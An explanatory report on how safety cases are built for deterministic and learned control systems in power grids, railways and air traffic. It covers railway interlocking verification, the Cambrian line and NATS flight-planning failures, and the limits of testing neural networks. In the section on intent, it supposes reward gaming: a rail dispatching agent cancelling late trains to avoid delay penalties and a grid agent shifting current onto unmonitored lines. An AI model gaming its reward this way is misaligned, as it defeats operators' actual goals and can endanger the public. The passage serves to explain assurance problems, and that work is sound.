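# Safety Cases for AI in the Control of Power Grids, Railways and Air Traffic

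## What a safety case is and where AI enters the control room

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write it before the system goes into service. In aviation, rail and several other industries, regulators often grant a certificate only if they find the argument convincing. The case holds only for that use and environment, so a case for a train on a fenced high-speed line does not show that the same train is safe on a branch line with level crossings.

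People run power grids, railways and air traffic from control rooms. The operators there (grid dispatchers, rail traffic controllers and air traffic controllers) monitor the network and intervene when it departs from the plan. Grids and railways also have protective equipment. Relays disconnect an overloaded power line, and railway interlockings prevent conflicting routes from being set. This equipment forms a deterministic control chain, meaning sensors, logic and actuators whose response to every input follows from a written specification. Network companies have begun to add AI to their control rooms, and some of it has learned its behaviour from data. Engineers cannot tell from the design what a learned component will do, so they cannot argue for its safety as they would for a relay's.

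### Claims, argument and evidence

Every safety case has three parts. The claims are statements that can be true or false, the evidence consists of things such as test reports and failure analyses, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. Many engineers draw this structure in the goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. Its current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the work of volunteers in the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The notation is graphical, but a fragment for an imaginary railway line L also works in words:

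- Goal 1: Train control on line L is acceptably safe.
- Context: Line L with its present track, trains and timetable, and the list of identified hazards.
- Strategy: Argument over each identified hazard in turn.
- Goal 2: The interlocking admits two trains to one track section no more often than the tolerable rate.
- Solution: Fault tree analysis and test report for the interlocking.

Goals are the claims, and each must be a full sentence. A solution only points to an item of evidence. The strategy explains why the lower goals are enough to establish the upper one, and here it depends on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. Assumptions, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported, have their own symbol in the notation. A reviewer would do well to start with the assumption about hazards, because a missing hazard can make Goal 1 false even if every line below it is true.

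Drawing an argument as a diagram helps critics see which parts to question, but SCSC itself stresses that it does not make the argument sound. In one of the standard's examples, the author assigns a strict safety grade to the primary protection system and a looser one to the secondary system, so a reader can ask what justifies the difference. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, warned that a diagram with "acceptably safe" already written at the top encourages the people drawing it to collect support for a conclusion they have assumed.

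### Hazard, risk and the conditions of use

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm: two trains on the same track section, a power line carrying more current than it can bear, more aircraft in a sector than its controller can keep apart. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. No network runs at zero risk, so a safety case is meant to show that the risk is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it in return for the service. British practice also requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking each further safety measure unless its cost and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A system that meets its numerical target can therefore still fail the test if the company has left out a cheap improvement. The same duty can also be a reason to adopt a new tool that removes risk at modest cost.

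Engineers assign a safety integrity level to each function that equipment must perform to control a hazard, such as "disconnect the line when it overheats". The level, from 1 to 4, sets how rarely the function may fail dangerously and how rigorously it must be developed. Each step up cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failure by a factor of ten. The level applies to the function, not to the whole product.

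The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which the safety case argues that it is safe. For a railway tool, it might name the lines, the mix of trains and the data feeds that must be available. In goal structuring notation, it would appear as context, which applies to the whole argument beneath it. Once the network is outside the domain, that argument no longer applies, however good the test results were.

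### What counts as a learned component

People use "AI" loosely in control rooms, so the safety case needs a narrower term. That term is "learned component", which means a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation, not from written rules.

Supervised models learn from examples with known answers. Engineers can train them on past weather and consumption to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, or on labelled camera images to recognise a person on the track. The model only makes the forecast or identification, and a person or another system decides how to act on it. Engineers can test the model by comparing its answers with what really happened.

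A reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose actions by acting in a simulator, receiving a numerical reward (higher for shorter delays, for example) and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Testing is harder because often nobody knows the one right action for a given situation. Testers must instead judge an action by its consequences, which unfold over the following minutes or hours and which the simulator may not reproduce faithfully.

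Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, uses both machine learning and conventional mathematics in its dispatching tools. Its *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) describes KI Dispo, which combines reinforcement learning with a simulated copy of the network and shows train companies' dispatchers the effect of an action up to an hour ahead. ADA-PMB, a tool for the dispatchers who manage the tracks, is mainly an optimiser that minimises total delay subject to written mathematical constraints. Learning plays a small part in it, according to Richta's *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (2025). A trained model suggests speed profiles to the optimiser as hints, which improves performance by up to about 10 per cent. A second model, which decides when to swap the order of trains, brought no significant gain in tests and is not in use.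 Since the constraints still bind the final plan, a bad hint should do little harm beyond lost time or punctuality.

GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, is called AI, although its first version uses no machine learning. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it calculates power flows for all the switching arrangements in scope and then searches for the best sequence over a day. The paper mentions machine learning only as one possible way to speed this up later. In *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, Richta (2025) advises asking which technology is meant whenever someone says AI. Anyone writing a safety case has to ask this too, because much of the older style of argument works for an optimiser with written constraints but not for a neural network.

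### One use in each sector

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for running power grids, railways and air traffic. Network companies from all three sectors defined its use cases. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes these use cases.

In the power grid, the task is to relieve congestion, which occurs when flows exceed the thermal, voltage or stability limits of the lines, or would exceed them after the loss of one more element. Operators can reroute power by switching, move generation from one plant to another, limit consumption or draw on batteries. Today they mostly work out these remedies by hand and check them in a simulation. The planned assistant would recommend remedies and learn from the operators' responses. Every remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy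 needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect automatically at 14:30 and a power station takes 20 minutes to change its output, the operator must decide by 14:10. Even good advice would be too late at 14:15, so a safety case that relies on the assistant needs a claim about the speed of its advice as well as the quality.

Railway operators re-schedule trains when delays, defects or short-notice maintenance upset the timetable. They change a train's speed, path or platform, and in an emergency they do so within minutes. On a dense network, a local fix can cause problems far away and hours later, so a machine that can compare many plans can help.

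Air traffic supervisors divide the airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers. They split a busy sector to spread the workload and merge quiet ones to free staff. They make some of these decisions an hour or two ahead, for example before a military exercise closes an area, and others within minutes, when a controller falls ill or a storm moves in. The proposed system would monitor traffic, predict when the sectors need changing, and either recommend a new layout or apply it.

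Humans and AI can share this work in three ways. The AI may only advise, leaving the operator to make and carry out each decision. The two may decide jointly, each proposing plans and checking the other's. Or the AI may make and carry out its own decisions under supervision, with people reviewing its performance and adjusting settings such as delay thresholds. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, grades AI on a comparable scale. The airspace case also includes an intermediate form, "management by consent", in which the AI acts once a human has approved. Mussi and colleagues concede that how far people can oversee such systems remains an open question.

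### Optimising functions and safety functions

How much the AI decides matters less for safety than what prevents its decisions from causing harm. An AI with an optimising function is used to reduce delay, cut costs or increase spare capacity, while existing protection limits the effects of its choices. An AI with a safety function is itself part of the protection, used to prevent a hazard or to stop one from causing harm.

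ADA-PMB is a clear case of optimising. It may recommend that an express overtake a freight train. The dispatcher accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a signaller checks that the move is safe before carrying it out. The interlocking still blocks any conflicting route, so bad advice leads to delays. On the line from Munich to Lindau, where a pilot began in March 2025, recommendations go directly to signallers on stretches that no dispatcher monitors. This removes the dispatcher's review but leaves the signaller's check and the interlocking in place.

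A useful way to tell whether an AI performs a safety function is to imagine its worst possible output. If protection outside the AI would still prevent harm, the AI performs an optimising function, and the safety case can rely on that protection. Otherwise, the AI performs a safety function, however its supplier describes it, and the safety case must show that the AI itself fails rarely enough.

Optimisation and protection are harder to separate in the grid than on the railway. A relay protects an overloaded power line by disconnecting it, but the current then shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload those as well. Congestion can therefore grow into a blackout even when every relay works as designed. An optimiser that keeps pushing the grid to its limits would also trigger the relays more often than their safety case assumed. So even when the AI only optimises, the network company has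 to show that it can neither bypass nor reset the protection, and that it does not reduce the safety margin the protection depends on.

Airspace is harder still, because the safeguard against a bad split by the tool is largely a human controller, whose performance depends on how the tool divides the airspace. Controllers, not sector boundaries, keep aircraft apart, with collision alarms as a last resort. A bad split can give one controller more traffic than a person can manage.

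### How far such systems were in use by late 2026

AI usually advised operators, but at least one prominent system acts automatically. At Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, AI activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps generation and consumption in balance and the frequency at 50 hertz. The tool began as an aid that operators hardly used, partly because it took up too much of their time. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, dates the move to a full autopilot to between January and May 2025. Operators now keep an overview and regularly check the results, according to Swissgrid (2026). Neither account names the method the tool uses, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the autopilot relies on machine learning.

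TenneT's GridOptions suggests switching plans but leaves every decision to people. Its first version covered nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where its plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who use it, and each completed the set tasks, some with help. The tool gave no poor advice in the trial, so the results show that operators can work with GridOptions, but not that they would catch its mistakes. The same study calls the use of AI advice in grid control rooms "still in its infancy". NESO, the British system operator, counted 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed and operational tools for optimising grid switching, and also judged the technology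 to be at an early stage.

The German railway has expanded its use of ADA-PMB through a series of pilots since 2020. Dispatchers around Frankfurt followed about 70 per cent of its recommendations on the order of merging trains (7,183 followed, 3,048 not). Richta reports that trains which ran as recommended improved their relative position by 100 seconds on average, but the dispatchers chose which advice to take, so some of that gain may come from their own judgement. Pitane Blue (2023) reported that an AI dispatching tool on suburban lines in Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main area avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022. These figures measure punctuality and are not direct evidence about safety.

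Air traffic was further behind, and Mussi and colleagues found supervisors still splitting and merging sectors without any integrated tool to help them. AI4REALNET develops and tests its own methods, including reinforcement-learning agents, in the simulators Grid2Op (power), Flatland (rail) and BlueSky (air traffic), according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The project runs until March 2027. Bessa's *AINETUS* gave April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the power grid components on a machine at the French grid company RTE.

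The large-scale use closest to a safety function is in China, where AI analyses video and radar along high-speed lines to detect people and objects on the track. In *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, 安 (2026) quotes a railway official who said that the network had 56,000 cameras and that nearly 310,000 valid alarms had been handled by April 2026. A safety case would also need the number of intrusions the system missed.

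## How the case is made for a deterministic control chain

Railway interlocking with automatic train protection illustrates the conventional argument well because engineers can state what the equipment must do in a few dozen rules. The interlocking lets a signal show "proceed" only when the route beyond it is safe. Automatic train protection brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or distance. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority by radio. The authority permits the train to run over a stated stretch of track and gives the speed limits there.

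### From hazards to an assessed system

Engineers start with the hazard analysis. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) names two outcomes that every signalling system has to prevent: collision, and derailment caused by points (the movable rails at a junction) shifting under a train. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators, defines the core hazard for train protection as a train exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". By this definition, the core hazard has not occurred if somebody gives ETCS the wrong speed limit and the train obeys it, so a separate requirement has to cover data quality.

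The engineers then turn the hazards into safety requirements. Nobody can prove that a railway will never have a collision, since drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals, and some operations, such as coupling, bring two trains together on purpose. Signalling experts therefore write narrower principles that keep the risk acceptable. One requires an overlap, a stretch of track beyond a red signal where a train that brakes late can still stop safely. Another forbids the interlocking from moving a set of points unless the track over them is clear.

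The specification describes how the equipment will meet those requirements. In an example from *Why does it fail?* (2026), a signal may show green only if the interlocking has reserved the route for a train movement. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) compares the whole logic to a mutual exclusion protocol, which stops two computer programs from using one resource at the same time; in a station, the resource is track. Britain's Solid State Interlocking runs the same core program at every site, with site-specific data that signalling engineers write much as they would write a program.

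Implementation comes next. Nobody can test every combination of inputs to the control software, so the European standard EN 50128 also governs how companies develop it. They work down from the client's needs to system requirements, software requirements, design and code, checking each stage against the one before. Then they test the software, from single modules up to the whole system.

Interlocking logic also permits mathematical proof, because every change of state follows from a written rule. SafeCap, a tool built by Iliasov and colleagues, checks that a safety rule holds when the interlocking starts and that no single update can break it. If both are true, the rule holds in every state the interlocking can reach. For about 50 rules and 10,000 possible updates, the tool must prove about 500,000 small statements. Checking each state individually would mean examining about 2²⁰⁰⁰ states,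 a number with more than 600 digits.

In six trials on British interlockings, SafeCap found known errors in minutes, where manual checking would have taken weeks. Twenty commercial projects followed. The tool also reported places where the logic was safe only because of some rule elsewhere in the layout. An engineer who later changed that rule could create a hazard without noticing. Signalling companies used these results in addition to manual checks and tests. A proof of this kind covers only the rules that somebody has written down, and it relies on separate safety cases for the safety of the hardware and wiring.

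Finally, people outside the project assess the argument, which the European standard EN 50129 divides into three kinds of safety case. A generic product case covers a reusable device, a generic application case covers a set of devices for one type of use, and a specific application case covers a single installation, both as designed and as built. An independent safety assessor reviews the documents, and on the British main line a panel at Network Rail, the infrastructure company, then decides whether to accept them. A supplier can therefore reuse a product's case for each sale, but each new railway has to check that the conditions in that case hold on its own lines.

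### Intent, correctness and innocuity

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same process in more general terms. Before any verification, somebody has to validate the safety requirements by showing that a system that met them would be safe in its environment. Three things then remain to verify.

- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. If trains must never exceed a temporary speed limit, the specification must say how the limit reaches the train, including after a computer restarts.
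- Correctness: the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification. The program does what the engineers wrote down, for every input.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. A programmer who needs one trigonometric function usually installs a whole library, and must show that the rest of it does no harm.

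All three depend on people understanding how the system works inside. The paper treats that understanding as the core of the conventional case and testing as support for it.

Validating the requirements has proved harder than verifying the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. Investigators traced the accidents to requirements that did not address the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight control software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor, a hazard the safety requirements had not addressed. A network company that reviews a safety case for the control room should probably spend more time on the hazards and the requirements than on the code.

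### Why a safe stop makes the rail case easier

Engineers distinguish a fault (a defect, such as a mistake in a program) from an error (a wrong value inside the system) and a failure (observable wrong behaviour). Fault avoidance means building the system so carefully that few faults remain. Fault tolerance means detecting an error and correcting it before it causes a failure, for example by switching to a spare computer. Failure management means trying to ensure that the failures that still happen are safe. For the conventional systems Bloomfield and Rushby describe, fault avoidance comes first, and fault tolerance deals mostly with broken hardware.

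Railways benefit most from failure management, because a stationary train is usually safe. Designers can let the equipment stop traffic whenever it meets a condition it cannot resolve. The safety case then has to show that dangerous failures are extremely rare, but failures that only stop traffic can be fairly common. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, the radio block centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year on this principle and issued no movement authorities until staff had finished their checks.

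The other two sectors have no comparable safe state. An air traffic company can hold departures on the ground but must still handle the aircraft already in flight, which cannot stop. A grid company can disconnect customers, but a blackout is one of the harms it is trying to prevent. Even on the railway, a safe stop only postpones part of the problem, because someone must restart the traffic and the restart needs its own safety argument.

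### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known numerical target comes from commercial aviation. Certification rules define a catastrophic failure condition as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It must be so unlikely that nobody anticipates it during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby turn this phrase into a rate. The aircraft of a modern type make about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights between them, at about 90 minutes each. At the upper end, that gives:

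10⁹ flights × 1.5 hours = 1.5 × 10⁹ flight hours

The rate of catastrophic failures has to be about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours, to keep the expected number for an aircraft type to around one or fewer. This figure is only an order of magnitude. At exactly that rate, the expected number is 1.5 for a type that flies 1.5 billion hours and 0.15 for one that flies 150 million.

European train control has nearly the same target. The specification for the Cambrian lines allowed 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for the equipment on one train and the same rate for one trackside assembly, which corresponds to safety integrity level 4. The limit for the core hazard was the sum of the two, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each train.

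These railway figures apply to random failures, such as a component wearing out, which engineers can estimate from records of similar parts. A mistake in a specification or a program has no comparable failure rate, because it is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. Testing alone cannot show that such mistakes will cause less than one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. The safety case has to rely on the rigour of the development process and on people's understanding of the design. A claim of "10⁻⁹ per hour" for software is therefore a judgement about how well people worked, although it looks like a measurement.

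### What each sector already has

Railways require the fullest written argument, with a safety case for each installation and an independent assessor. Air traffic relies more on the company's own procedures. NATS, which controls en-route traffic over Britain, has a safety management system that the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), has approved. NATS notifies the CAA of each significant change to its systems, and the CAA chooses which to audit. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel, reports that the regulator audited 17 of 69 changes in 2022 and 38 of 101 in 2023. Assurance of the other changes relied mainly on the company's own assessment.

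Power grids outside nuclear plants often have no comparable document. Grid companies rely mostly on protection relays and on reliability standards, which require, for example, that the network survive the loss of any one element. A company can meet these standards without writing an argument that links control-room hazards to evidence about its software.

A railway that adds a learned component can start from its existing safety case and identify which claims the component affects. A grid company may have to write the case first, which adds work to an AI project. The case would need a list of hazards, a tolerable rate for each, and an account of what currently prevents a bad switching decision from causing a blackout. The general standard IEC 61508 offers a starting point that is not specific to railways. *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* explains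 that the standard begins with equipment that is hazardous in itself and calls for safety-related systems that reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

### The Cambrian line, 2017

A deterministic chain is not necessarily predictable, as two incidents in British control systems suggest. Neither incident involved AI.

On the evening of 19 October 2017, the radio block centre for the Cambrian lines detected a conflict over a movement authority and restarted itself, as its designers intended. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions because the centre kept them in volatile memory. A separate computer called GEST should then have sent them again, but part of its software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and it sent nothing. Procedure required the signallers to compare the GEST screen with a printed list before reopening the line. The screen still showed the data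 from before the restart, with every restriction in green.

Four trains ran the next morning without the restrictions. One approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where Network Rail had set a limit of 30 km/h to give people crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt, and the train's driver reported the fault, which the three earlier drivers had not done.

The safety argument for this arrangement had a gap. Train protection had to reach safety integrity level 4, but GEST met only level 2, which permits dangerous failures a hundred times as often. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, intended the signallers' check to make up the difference. That could work only if the screen and the upload could not fail together, but in GEST both depended on the same piece of software. Nobody had written into the requirements that the two needed separate data paths, and RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain, who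 worked from specifications prepared in France, probably did not know this.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this was mainly a failure of intent, because the specification left out a condition that safety depended on. It was also a failure of correctness. The software requirements called for a screen that constantly showed the state of the radio block centre, but no validation test checked what the screen would show if the software behind it stopped.

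The argument also relied on evidence about a different system. Ansaldo STS wrote no generic product safety case for GEST and argued instead that GEST matched the version for a new French high-speed line and that the changes for Wales did no harm. The French design was still unfinished. Its engineers later moved the speed restrictions into permanent memory so that track maintenance staff wouldn't have to verify them after every restart. That change also removed the hazard, but the Cambrian system kept the old design.

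The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, nearly found the problem. It recorded the lack of a full independent assessment of the French version as a finding in the most serious category, but closed the finding after reading a review by the French railway SNCF that predated the change of memory. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the weakness. It also found that Network Rail, as the client, had reviewed the documents without noticing the gap. Repairs to the process took years. The rail regulator closed the recommendation for a mandatory procedure on the client's role (Stewart, 2023), and later the one for a technical solution that would remove the need for the signallers' check (Stewart, 2024).

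### The flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

NATS uses a system called FPRSA-R to extract the British part of each flight's route and pass it on for display to controllers. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software found the point where the flight would enter British airspace and searched for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan. It then accepted DVL, the code for Deauville in France, because the original plan contained the same code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

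The flight now appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers. The backup computer took over, received the same flight plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

Staff could process about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. NATS restricted traffic for seven hours. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the CAA panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS found from radar and other safety data, in its own final report, that the failure had caused no flight safety events.

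The case held as a safety argument, because the equipment failed as designed, controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, and the restrictions kept traffic at a level they could handle. The argument did not cover keeping the service running. The CAA had not audited the changes to FPRSA-R, largely because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. The panel asked the CAA to give more weight to airspace capacity when it selects systems for audit.

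The panel held that the software should have been designed to set the offending plan aside and carry on with the others instead of shutting down. NATS answered that a full stop was the safest choice because the software could not determine whether one plan was at fault or many. That is a reasonable defence of the first shutdown, but a weaker one of giving the same plan to the backup. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented the plan from reaching the backup.

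The backup ran the same software on the same hardware, so it protected against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most critical systems, such as radio and radar, but considered that too expensive for this one. The program's determinism made matters worse, because the backup was bound to fail in the same way as the main system when given the same input.

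The mistake was one of correctness, because the supplier's programmers left out logic for handling duplicate waypoint names that was described in a NATS design document. The two investigations differ on how firmly NATS had asked for it. The panel wrote that NATS had identified the requirement and specified it to the supplier. According to NATS, the detailed steps were in a guide and were "not fully formalised as requirements". This matters because somebody has to trace a formal requirement into the code and write a test for it.

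Neither testing nor operation revealed the fault because only a flight plan with six particular attributes could trigger it, and none had appeared among 15 million live plans in five years or more than 400,000 test plans. NATS later discovered that a separate check in the original 2018 software would have sent the plan to staff for manual handling. The supplier left out this check when it rewrote that part of the program in 2021. The 15 million plans are therefore good evidence of how rarely such a plan occurs, but only the plans since 2021 are evidence of the reliability of the software that failed.

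Both control chains were deterministic, but the people responsible for them did not know what the equipment would do in a situation it eventually met. Determinism did help them investigate afterwards. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 system in a simulator, fed it the same flight plan and saw it handle the plan correctly, which is how the company learned about the missing check. After the Cambrian failure, Hitachi STS, which had taken over Ansaldo's business, built a replica of the control centre and worked out from the software how GEST could fail. But staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service, so RAIB could name database corruption only as the probable cause.

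## Which steps fail when a component is learned

Once training ends, a neural network is usually as deterministic as an interlocking. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers it uses to combine its inputs. When engineers freeze the weights, the network performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so the same input gives the same output. Results can still vary if a program chooses among actions partly by chance, or if parallel processors add numbers in a different order from run to run, which alters the last decimal places. Engineers can usually switch off both effects.

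Ordinary software also seems to fail at random, because its inputs arrive from the outside world in an order nobody can predict, as Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A neural network with frozen weights seems to fail at random for the same reason.

The network has no specification from which engineers can derive its response to a new input. When a combination of trains and routes comes up for the first time, a signalling engineer can read the rules and work out what the interlocking will do and what it ought to do. With a network, the engineer can only run the input and look at the output. This shows how the network responds to that one input, but the engineer cannot tell from the weights, of which there may be millions, whether the response was safe.

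Much of the conventional process still works despite this loss. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into eight steps and find that learning mainly undermines two, the system specification and the verification. The first five steps describe the environment, the requirements and the hazards, and a grid company can carry them out for a learned adviser as it would for any other tool. For example, it can still list "a recommended switching sequence overloads a line" as a hazard and set a tolerable rate for it. These steps are harder for general-purpose models, because the developers do not know where people will use them, so the company that applies such a model has to do the early steps itself. The eighth step is the safety case, and any gap in verification carries over into it.

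### Intent: examples and rewards in place of a specification

Engineers show intent for an interlocking by comparing its specification with the safety requirements. A learned component has no such specification, so its developers have to define the intended behaviour through training examples or a reward.

Training examples only partly specify what a learned component should do. Developers hope that a network which handles the training examples correctly will handle all similar cases correctly, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this, and nobody has defined "similar". The examples may also be wrong. Training takes so much data that developers often let another AI system label it, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not count such data as high quality.

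A reward can misstate the goal. Suppose a rail agent is penalised for every minute a train arrives late. A cancelled train never arrives, so it incurs no penalty, and the agent may learn to cancel trains that are running late. If the developers add a penalty for cancellations, the agent may then learn to hold a nearly empty branch-line train for an hour to save ten other trains seven minutes each, which the railway didn't want either. In a power grid, a reward that penalises overloads only on monitored lines would favour moving the current to unmonitored ones.

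These are failures of intent, like the missing requirement for separate data paths on the Cambrian line. They are harder to find, though, because a reviewer can spot a missing rule by reading the list, while a gap in a reward may show only in the trained agent's behaviour, and perhaps only in situations that the testers never tried. A reward also combines hazards and delays into a single score. If the developers set the penalty for a hazard at 1,000 points and for a minute of delay at one point, saving 1,001 minutes outweighs the hazard. A written constraint, such as those in ADA-PMB, does not allow this trade-off.

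### Correctness: accuracy is only an average

SafeCap can prove that a rule always holds for an interlocking, whereas developers of a neural network usually report its average accuracy on test data not used in training. A tool that decides every five minutes and is right 99.9 per cent of the time makes about 105 mistakes a year, and the operator cannot tell from the average when to expect them.

Some of these mistakes come from brittleness, which means that a small change in the input abruptly changes the output. Researchers have made networks misclassify images by altering them in ways that people cannot see, and small stickers on real traffic signs can have the same effect. Abrupt changes are normal in protection equipment, but a relay trips at a documented limit, whereas nobody knows where the network's limits lie.

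Brittleness can do harm without an attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensor systems classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact and as something else at 5.2 seconds, then alternated between the two. They classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, as unknown at 1.5 seconds and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. The car detected her more than five seconds before impact but never determined her path. Much of the blame lies with the poor method Uber's engineers designed for combining the sensors, so the crash is not purely an example of a neural network failing.

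Mathematicians can prove that some networks are robust, meaning that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. So far this works only for fairly simple networks. Robustness is also not enough for a safety case, because a robust network can give a wrong output and keep giving it when the input changes slightly.

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in operation differ from those used in training and testing. A demand forecast trained before many households had solar panels will predict too much demand at midday. A dispatching agent trained on last year's timetable may handle this year's badly. If a conflict closes a neighbouring country's airspace, a sector-planning tool may receive traffic unlike any in its training data. A learned tool can also cause the shift itself, when operators follow its advice and run the grid in states they used to avoid.

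An interlocking tolerates most of these changes because its rules refer to track sections and points and apply whatever the timetable. Conventional software also fails on inputs that its programmers did not foresee, as happened with the duplicate waypoint names, but engineers could compare that code with a design document that stated what the program should cover. No document defines the limits of what a neural network has learned. Even if the company writes an operational design domain, the network may depend on some feature of the data that nobody listed.

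Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that new difficult cases do not become rarer as developers collect more of them. They doubt that any test set would have included the accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which then dragged her for several yards. Network operators face a similar problem, since they most need good advice during rare combinations of storm, maintenance and equipment failure.

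A component that learns online keeps adjusting its weights in service. The assistant planned in AI4REALNET, for example, would learn from operators' responses to its recommendations. Engineers then have no fixed version to examine, and every test result applies to an earlier version. Network companies can avoid this by freezing the weights between releases, although each release may still need re-approval.

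### Innocuity: no leftover parts to inspect

In conventional software, engineers can identify code that serves no requirement and examine it separately. They cannot do this with a neural network, because the same weights contribute to many outputs and nobody can separate the weights that serve a safety requirement from the rest.

Developers can save data and time by taking a network that somebody else has trained and adapting it to, say, images of railway track, but this makes the problem larger. It is like installing a whole software library to use one function, except that the network comes with no list of its functions. The company can limit the damage by letting the component choose only among actions that conventional software has already checked. This rules out certain outputs, but the network remains as hard to inspect as before.

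### Whether networks are still opaque

Intent, correctness and innocuity all fail because nobody understands the component well enough to predict its behaviour in every circumstance. Interpretability researchers are trying to change this, and by June 2025 they had begun to link learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons. Bloomfield and Rushby, who revised their report that month, judged this to be "still some way from the understanding required for assurance".

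The judgement still held in late 2026 for large networks. Researchers could by then describe more of what happens inside a model, but they could not fully explain how a large network arrives at its outputs. Partial understanding helps in finding faults, but it is not enough for verification, because a claim that an adviser never recommends an overload has to cover the cases that nobody has looked at.

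Some learned components are also more opaque than others. A small forecasting network may be simple enough for engineers to prove some of its properties, and its safety case can then use those proofs. A safety case should therefore state the network's size and what its developers have proved about it, rather than just assert that AI is a black box.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If engineers cannot derive the component's behaviour, they might try to test it for long enough instead. Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it. Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing at about 50–50. The result follows if one treats every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. The chance of surviving a further *m* hours is then:

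n ÷ (n + m)

This is one half when *m* equals *n*. Even that probability for the next 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ hours of testing, which would take more than a century with 1,000 copies tested at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli at about the same time. Later writers often credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they denied having set one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing the company can afford. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the strictest safety integrity level, but also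 recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

For example, a control-room adviser might make one recommendation every five minutes, day and night, without making a dangerous one in its first year.

12 per hour × 24 hours × 365 days = 105,120 recommendations

−ln(0.05) ÷ 105,120 ≈ 2.85 × 10⁻⁵

A year without failures shows with 95 per cent confidence that the adviser fails in no more than about 2.85 of every 100,000 recommendations. If the true rate were higher, such a year would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The bound still allows about three dangerous recommendations a year, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, while even the lowest safety integrity level requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour from a function in continuous use. A year without failures is therefore far too little evidence if the adviser performs a safety function,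 though the company may not need to meet that level if the operator and the protection equipment would stop a bad recommendation.

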